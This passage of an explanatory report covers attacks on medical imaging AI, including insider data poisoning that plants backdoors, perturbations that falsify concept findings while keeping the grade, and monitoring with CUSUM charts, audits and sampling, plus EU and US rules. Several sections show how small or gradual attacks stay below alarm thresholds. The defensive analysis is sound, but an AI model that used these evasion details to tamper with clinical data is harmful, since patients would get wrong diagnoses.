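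Abtahi and colleagues concentrate on insiders, such as radiology technicians and data analysts, who can add false records as part of their normal work. They collected experiments in which 100 to 500 poisoned examples could plant a backdoor, regardless of dataset size. An insider attacking concept labels might therefore need to falsify far less than 2% of a large collection. But the experiments mostly used standard research datasets, and the review's eight hospital scenarios are projections, "not documented incidents". Its estimates that such attacks would go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months or longer come from expert judgement.

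In one organ transplant scenario, an insider alters 500 to 1,000 historical records, an AI system learns from them to favour certain centres, and nobody notices for three to five years. Abtahi and colleagues give this scenario a low confidence rating. The doctors in Göttingen gained the same advantage for their own patients by falsely ticking "dialysis".

Research on attacks doesn't match these risks well. Chang and colleagues reviewed 101 security papers and found that 43.8% dealt with adversarial examples and 41.1% with diagnosis from images. Only 8.2% dealt with attacks that disable a system, as ransomware does. About 2% dealt with predicting the risk of disease, although doctors use points scores most for that purpose.

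There are two good answers to the objection. The simpler routes become harder as checks improve, and Finlayson and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) that fraud already adapts to software. They describe "upcoding", in which a provider looks for subtle combinations of billing codes that influence how much an insurer pays, and suggest that this is arguably already an adversarial attack on a reimbursement algorithm. If insurers begin to ask for the scan and have a model check it, some of the same people will have a reason to alter scans. Finlayson and colleagues also expect models to judge the results of drug trials, where a small shift in many images could be worth billions of dollars.

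Altering images is also easier to repeat than tampering with samples. Adding urine to a blood sample takes a willing member of staff every time, but a program can alter thousands of X-rays overnight without leaving a missing bill or an empty dialysis log for auditors to find. The altered file would still differ from the original on the scanner, so an insurer that compared the two could catch the fraud without a robust model.

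Attacks that go unnoticed are not reported, so the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that none have happened. Still, this lack suggests that hospitals should first fix simple weaknesses, such as unpatched computers and unverified entries. Robust training makes more sense for a model that decides without a doctor, using files supplied by someone who profits from the decision.

### Accidental errors

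Another objection is that ordinary errors harm far more patients than attackers do. Abtahi and colleagues mention a kidney function formula that adjusted results by race. Doctors used it for decades, and without any attacker's involvement, it delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation until its removal in 2022. The formula was public and simple enough for anyone to read, so interpretability alone didn't lead to a quick correction.

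The flawed models for Covid-19 and diabetic eye disease also failed by accident. A developer with a limited budget would probably save more patients by collecting images from several hospitals than by defending against invisible perturbations.

The two aims partly overlap. Checking a sample of concept labels against the images catches both careless and dishonest annotators. Abtahi and colleagues point out that a backdoor that makes a model miss disease in one group of patients would look like ordinary bias. A hospital that investigates unequal error rates might therefore discover either. But resisting perturbations doesn't by itself help a model handle a new camera or a different population, because those changes are much larger than the ones robust training prepares it for.

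Accuracy matters most here. A defence that lowers accuracy by seven percentage points causes 70 extra errors for every 1,000 patients, even if nobody ever attacks the model. In a screening program, that would do serious harm to protect against an event that nobody has documented.

### Testing before deployment

The case for testing is stronger than the case for robust training, because testing a model does not make it worse for patients. A hospital can also use a test to check whether the defence it bought works. But Khan and colleagues report that their first results made their model look much more robust than it was. They had accidentally included the training penalty in the quantity that the attack program tried to increase, which misdirected the attack. They warn other researchers about this mistake.

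Such errors are common. In 2020 Croce and Hein retested published defences with a standard set of four attacks. Of the 49 defences without random elements, 48 were less robust than their designers had reported. Accuracy under attack was more than 10 percentage points lower than reported for 13 of them, and more than 30 points lower for eight.

An interpretable model needs extra tests because its answer and its reasons can fail separately, as they did for the knee X-rays. A useful report would give the model's accuracy under attack and the share of findings that an attacker can falsify without changing the answer. The tests should use images from the hospital's own scanners and include an attacker who knows how the defence works.

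Testing a model against deliberate attacks need not be expensive. Zhang and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single RTX 4090, a graphics card made for gaming computers, even though some tests involved more than a million altered pictures. But according to Abtahi and colleagues, regulators and clinical trials rarely require such tests, so a hospital that wants the results will usually have to ask the vendor for them.

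## Monitoring concept-level metrics in deployed systems

A test before purchase can't account for later changes, such as new cameras, software updates, or different people getting access to the images. Sridhar therefore recommends tracking concept-level robustness as a key performance indicator in deployed systems, alongside accuracy. The suggested metrics are the attackability score and the smallest change that flips an answer, but each is the reciprocal of the other, so tracking one is enough. Sridhar doesn't specify how often to compute them or what value should worry a hospital.

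The advice is sound even though these two metrics are weak. A concept bottleneck model produces a list of named findings for every patient, which a hospital can count, check and compare over time. An opaque classifier with a saliency map produces nothing as easy to count.

### Five metrics

| Metric | What it measures | Needs expert labels? | How often | What it could catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
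| Concept rate | Share of images on which the model reports a concept | No | Weekly | A new camera, a faulty update, an attack on many images |
| Audited concept accuracy | Share of findings that match an expert's reading of a sample | Yes | Monthly | Wrong findings, even if the grade is right |
| Correction rate | How often clinicians change a concept | No extra ones | Weekly | Errors that clinicians notice |
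| Stability under noise | How far concept values move when software adds slight random noise | No | Every image | Fragile findings, some doctored images |
| Attackability, median and worst 5% | How close the answers are to flipping | No | Every image | More borderline patients, an update that made answers easier to flip |

Concept rates are the easiest metric to track, because the model already produces the scores they are based on. The knee model rates each finding on a continuous scale, so a hospital would count the images that score above a fixed cutoff for that finding.

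Audits show most directly whether the findings are true, and they give results quickly. A radiologist can tell today whether an X-ray shows a bone spur, while it may take years to learn whether the knee needed surgery. But audits can require many images. Alkan and colleagues recommend at least 200 patients with an outcome and 200 without it for a precise check of a model's risk estimates. If the same rule of thumb holds for concepts, a hospital would have to re-read about 1,000 images for a finding that appears on 20% of them, and about 10,000 for one that appears on 2%. The hospital could save work by re-reading only the images on which the model reports the rare finding, but it would not see the cases the model missed.

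Corrections take no extra work to collect, but they are hard to interpret. If clinicians used to correct 3% of the "narrowing" values and now correct 0.5%, the model may have improved, or they may have stopped checking. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends tracking how often users override a system and how long they take to respond. If both numbers fall, inattention is the more likely explanation. A hospital could test this by inserting a few images with known false findings, as airports insert fictional weapons into baggage scans, provided that the false findings never reach a patient's record.

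Software can measure the stability of concept values by adding different random noise to perhaps 20 copies of an image and comparing the results. This can expose a doctored image because noise disturbs the precise pixel values that an adversarial perturbation depends on. If the model rates "irregular border" at 0.4 on a photograph and near 0.8 on most of the noisy copies, a dermatologist should look at the photograph. Hu and colleagues' defence for medical images also relied on noise, and it helped much more on skin lesions than on Covid-19 or retinal scans. An attacker who knows about the check can look for a perturbation that still works after noise is added.

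The attackability score of a fixed set of test images stays the same until someone changes the model, so the hospital has to compute it on new patients. Sridhar also reports the median and the 95th percentile, which are more useful than the average because an attacker can pick the easy cases. If the median is 2 and the 95th percentile is 20, a typical answer flips after a change of 0.5, but one answer in 20 flips after a change of 0.05 or less. A doctor should look at the patients in that group again whether or not anyone is attacking the model. The score might also expose a careless attack, because an attacker who makes the smallest change that removes a flag leaves the lesion right next to the boundary, where the score is very high.

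### When a change is large enough to investigate

Suppose a knee model has long reported bone spurs on 20% of images, and the hospital sends it 1,000 images a week. The weekly rate will vary by chance even if nothing changes. The standard error is the typical size of that variation:

standard error = √(0.20 × 0.80 / 1,000) = 0.0126, or about 1.3 percentage points

One week, the model predicts spurs on 26% of the images. This six-point rise is 4.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a rise that large less than once in 100,000 weeks.

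A shift of two standard errors happens by chance about one time in 20, so a hospital monitoring 100 concepts would get about five false alarms a week at that threshold. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of concepts. To keep the weekly risk of any false alarm at 5%, the hospital allows a 0.05% risk for each concept, which corresponds to a threshold of about 3.5 standard errors. It should then expect two or three false alarms a year, and the week with 26% would still raise an alarm.

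| Images with spurs, out of 1,000 | Rate | Distance from normal, in standard errors | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 205 | 20.5% | 0.4 | No |
| 220 | 22% | 1.6 | No |
| 245 | 24.5% | 3.6 | Yes |
| 260 | 26% | 4.7 | Yes |

In the first row, an attacker adds a false spur to the X-rays of five chosen patients. The weekly number of images with spurs normally varies by about 13, so nobody could notice five more. Even an attacker who doctored 30 images a week would usually go undetected.

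The calculation assumes that the 20% comes from a long reference period. If the hospital compared the week with just the previous one, both rates would vary by chance, and a rise of six points would be 3.4 standard errors, just below the alarm threshold. Real rates also vary more than the formula predicts, because patients don't arrive at random. For example, a sports clinic may send all its knee patients in the same week. The hospital should measure how much the rate varied from week to week during the reference period. If the typical variation was two points, a rise to 26% would be only three times that and would not raise an alarm. For rare concepts, with perhaps three cases a week, the formula is unreliable and software should calculate the exact probabilities.

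An alarm may also have a harmless cause. Suppose spurs appear on 60% of severe knees and 10% of mild ones. If 20% of knees are severe, the overall rate of spurs is 20%. If a specialist starts referring more serious cases and the share of severe knees rises to 32%, the overall rate rises to 26%, although the model works as well as before. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends testing each outcome group separately, because a change in the mix of patients does not change the pattern within each group. For the knee model, the hospital would check the rate of spurs among severe knees and among mild ones. This is also a good way to look for the attack by Sinha and colleagues, which changes the findings but keeps the grade, as long as the attacker uses it on many patients.

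### Slow changes

The weekly alarm doesn't take earlier weeks into account, so it misses small changes that persist. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) control chart keeps a running total. Each week, it adds the distance from normal in standard errors, minus an allowance for chance, and the total never falls below zero.

With an allowance of 0.5 standard errors and an alarm threshold of 8, an attacker who adds spurs to 20 images a week raises the total by about 1.1 a week and triggers the alarm after about eight weeks. An attacker who alters only five images a week causes a shift of 0.4 standard errors, which is less than the allowance, so the alarm would take more than three years on average to go off. Monitoring 100 concepts with these settings would produce a false alarm roughly once every two years.

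*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) uses a CUSUM chart to check whether an image classifier's predicted probabilities match actual outcomes. The method requires the true outcomes but no access to the model's internals, so a hospital could run it on a vendor's product.

The hospital should keep its reference period fixed. *Spurious Correlations in Concept Drift* (2024) describes some detectors that respond to an alarm by refilling the reference period with recent data. This makes sense after a change of camera, but after an attack it would mean comparing later weeks with doctored data. Comparing each week with the one before is worse, because an attacker could raise the rate by one point a week, from 20% to 30% in ten weeks, without triggering an alarm. Comparison with a fixed 20% would trigger the alarm around the fifth week.

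### Attacks that need a check of each case

Weekly totals cannot reveal five targeted patients, so a person or a program has to check individual images. The obvious method is to re-read a random sample. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes this for software that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, because there is no radiologist's report for the usual comparison.

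If a radiologist re-reads 50 of the 1,000 weekly images, there is about a 23% chance that the sample includes at least one of the five doctored ones. If the attacks continue every week, the chance of having sampled at least one reaches 92% after ten weeks. Random re-reading is therefore useful against repeated attacks but will probably miss a single one. The radiologist also has to recognise the false finding as more than an ordinary mistake.

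Sampling the cases where people gain from cheating is much more efficient. Suppose 100 of the weekly images support a claim for an expensive operation, and all five doctored images are among them. Re-reading 50 of those 100 takes the same amount of work and has about a 97% chance of including at least one doctored image. Eurotransplant's auditors did something similar when they started with reports of dialysis for patients with normal creatinine.

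A second model can check every image. Abtahi and colleagues propose that radiologists review cases in which the current model disagrees with its earlier versions or with other vendors' models. For organ allocation, they would compare an AI system's ranking with MELD and with clinicians' judgement. They say that none of these arrangements has been validated, and they have not assessed the costs. An older version is a good check against a backdoor if it predates the tampering, but it is less useful against adversarial perturbations, which often fool similar models too.

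| Attack | Would concept rates show it? | Check of the single case |
|---|---|---|
| False findings on a few knee X-rays | No | Re-read the image or compare the file with the scanner's original |
| A planted mark that reverses a skin diagnosis | No, a prototype network has no named concepts | Run a second model, or the same model on a cropped photograph |
| A trigger made of several concepts, used on a few patients | No | Compare the listed concepts with the image |
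| False dialysis reports for many patients | Possibly, if someone compares centres | Look for the dialysis log |
| False concept labels that make the model wrong in general | Sometimes | Audited accuracy is enough |

Software that flags unusual combinations of concepts is not a practical way to find a concept trigger when the list of concepts is long. If five concepts each appear on 20% of images, independently of one another, all five appear together on about one image in 3,000. But a list of 100 concepts contains about 75 million groups of five, so nearly every patient will have some combination that has never occurred before. The check is more realistic for a list of ten concepts, which contains 252 groups of five.

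### Research on detecting drift

Drift is a change over time in the data a deployed model receives, or in how inputs relate to correct answers. Computer scientists call the second kind "concept drift", but "concept" there does not refer to findings such as bone spurs. Concept drift occurs, for example, when a hospital adopts a stricter definition of severe arthritis, so that the same X-ray now has a different correct grade.

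The statistics still carry over to named concepts. Ayers and Ramanan (2025), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Neural Networks Using Chi-squared Goodness of Fit Testing*, tested three types of network under simulated drift and detected falls in accuracy without examining the networks' outputs. The chi-squared test compares the expected count in each category with the observed one. In the knee example, the hospital expects 200 images with spurs and 800 without, and sees 260 and 740:

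60² / 200 + 60² / 800 = 18 + 4.5 = 22.5

This is the square of 4.7, so for a single concept the test gives the same result as the standard error. Unlike the standard error, the test can combine many categories, such as four grades of severity for each finding, into one number.

*Spurious Correlations in Concept Drift* also describes a method that comes closer to monitoring why a model makes its predictions. Software computes at regular intervals which inputs mattered most to the model, measures how much this explanation differs from earlier ones, and feeds the difference to an ordinary drift detector. The first step would be unnecessary for a concept bottleneck model, which already lists its concepts.

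Other researchers try to reduce the number of labels needed. *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration between Concordia University and the telecoms company Ericsson, describes a detector called CDSeer that was tested on eight datasets and deployed on private industrial data. On the industrial data, its alarms were 57.1% more precise than those of the best earlier method of its type, and it needed 99% fewer labels. Needing so few labels would make audits much cheaper if CDSeer also worked on medical images.

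*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* compares three detection methods on X-rays from the period when Covid-19 emerged and on drift that the researchers created. Model performance was a poor guide to whether the images had changed, and detection depended heavily on the number of images. A small clinic may therefore have too few patients for weekly drift checks, whichever method it uses.

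### False alarms and late outcomes

People who get too many false alarms start to ignore all alarms. The Bonferroni correction limits alarms caused by chance, but not alarms about real changes that do no harm. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, notes that detectors that work without labels may flag shifts that don't affect a model's overall performance. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that predicts which customers will leave from their age and recent page visits. Monitoring these inputs can show that they have changed, but not whether the change makes the model wrong.

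When an alarm goes off, a hospital can re-read 50 images with the affected concept instead of switching off the model. It should be careful about retraining. If an attacker caused the alarm, the recent images contain the attacker's false findings, and a model trained on them would learn those too.

Final outcomes would show whether an alarm matters, but they arrive late. A missed melanoma may take months or years to become apparent. Pathologists also mostly examine lesions that somebody found suspicious, so many false "benign" answers are never discovered. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* suggests substitutes for the missing outcomes, much as drug trials measure blood pressure instead of waiting for heart attacks. The substitute labels could come from simple rules, knowledge bases or another model. Concepts that a radiologist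 has checked are also a good substitute, but the model's own concepts are not, because an attacker may have falsified them.

### Metrics that reward ignoring the image

A useless model could do well on most of the five metrics:

- A concept predictor that reported spurs on a random 20% of patients would keep a perfectly steady rate.
- One that gave every image the same values would be perfectly stable under noise.
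- A final layer that hardly used the concepts would have an attackability score close to zero.

The last case resembles Sridhar's most heavily penalised models. Clinicians might also stop correcting such a model because their corrections would not change its answer. The correction rate would then fall, which would be falsely reassuring.

The hospital can detect the first two cases from audited accuracy. To detect the third, it can use the same audits to replace the model's concept values with the radiologist's and check whether the grades improve, as they did in Koh and colleagues' experiments. If this correction used to improve the grades but no longer does, the final layer has stopped using the concepts properly, or the concepts no longer mean what their names suggest. A vendor who reports a falling attackability score after an update should also have to report how much the correction improves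 the grades.

### What hospitals do now

Most hospitals are far from tracking individual concepts. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of US practice, 58.1% of hospitals in a national sample monitored AI tools after introducing them in 2024. Most of those did not continuously check for drift, and 47.4% of hospitals did not evaluate accuracy after deployment.

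The review also describes a Covid-19 diagnostic model that researchers followed for 19 weeks. Its AUC was around 0.70 overall (0.5 is guessing) but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 in different parts of the period. An alarm set for a drop of 0.03 would have gone off even though performance was stable overall.

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reports that where monitoring exists, it often consists of informal complaints, occasional audits and reports of harm. The paper tests, in simulation, a shared, federated service for radiology departments, in which each hospital keeps its images and passes on only summary results. This design suits concept rates well, since a hospital could share "spurs on 26% of images" without sharing any patient's record. Abtahi and colleagues warn that privacy laws such as HIPAA in the US and the GDPR in Europe can hinder comparisons of patients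 across institutions, which makes patterns of tampering harder to find.

In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand call for re-evaluation at least once a year, and more often where a failure would put patients at greater risk. They see significant advantages in continuous monitoring and consider it necessary before any system works autonomously. A yearly check is reasonable for slow drift, but an attack that started just after one could go undetected for a year.

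### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including models that assess creditworthiness and many medical devices. Its central text on security, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, adversarial examples and other attacks.

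As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the dates back by a year or more:

| System | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready, and advises companies not to count on another extension.

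Even then, the rules will not cover some medical models. A system on the market before the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, and the vendor can keep selling the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Commission may also limit some requirements, including those of Article 15, where other EU law on a product protects people equally well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify where, and it can consider medical devices, among other products.

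The Act also obliges providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, under a written plan. The Commission was originally going to set a binding template for the plan, but the 2026 regulation replaced this with guidance that includes a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Providers could therefore include concept rates and audits in their plans or leave them out.

Article 15 doesn't name any specific metric, but it asks the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which could cover concepts. It is unclear whether the article covers an attack that falsifies the findings but leaves the grade unchanged. Nolte (2024), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, reads it as requiring resilience against disruptions of performance. If performance means the accuracy of the grade, the attack on knee X-rays didn't disrupt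 it. If the list of findings counts as an output, however, the attack altered it, and Article 15 requires resilience against attempts to alter outputs.

Another gap in the wording is that it refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties". A surgeon who enters false data about his own patients, as in Göttingen, is authorised to use the system and is arguably not a third party.

### What US rules require

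In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI-enabled medical devices, and most of its advice on monitoring is not binding. Its main document on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is a draft from January 2025. The FDA put the final version in the second tier of an earlier priority list, then moved it to the top tier in October 2026 for the following 12 months, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

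The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices treats a performance monitoring plan as a way to reduce risk, according to CIToday's *FDA issues draft guidance for development of AI-enabled medical devices* (2025). Faegre Drinker's *FDA makes draft guidance available on lifecycle management and marketing submission recommendations* reports that the draft's cybersecurity section lists seven risks that manufacturers of connected devices should address: data poisoning, model inversion or stealing, model evasion, data leakage, overfitting, model bias and performance drift. Poisoning and evasion cover most of the attacks on concept models, but concepts and explanations do not appear in the list.

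Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires makers of "cyber devices", roughly those with software that can connect to the internet, to submit a plan for how they will find and fix security vulnerabilities after the device is sold. The section covers device vulnerabilities generally and sets no metric for a model's findings.

The FDA also lets manufacturers agree on updates in advance. A predetermined change control plan describes which modifications a company will make to a device and how it will assess them, as the law firm Knobbe Martens explains. Changes that follow the plan don't need a new application as long as the device remains safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The final guidance on these plans, from August 2025, is not binding either. A vendor that expects to retrain its concept predictor could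 promise in the plan to keep audited concept accuracy above a stated level and to show that corrected concepts still improve the model's answers.

The FDA is still collecting ideas on monitoring. In late 2025, it asked for comments, due 1 December, on practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in real use (Yoo and Bailey, 2025, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*). In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on generative AI devices that includes monitoring after sale (FDA, 2026), but National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper sets no current expectations.

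No EU or US rule appears to require vendors to report concept-level metrics, so a hospital that wants them has to write them into the purchase contract, along with the right to export every concept value the model produces. Without that export, the hospital can't calculate even the weekly rates.
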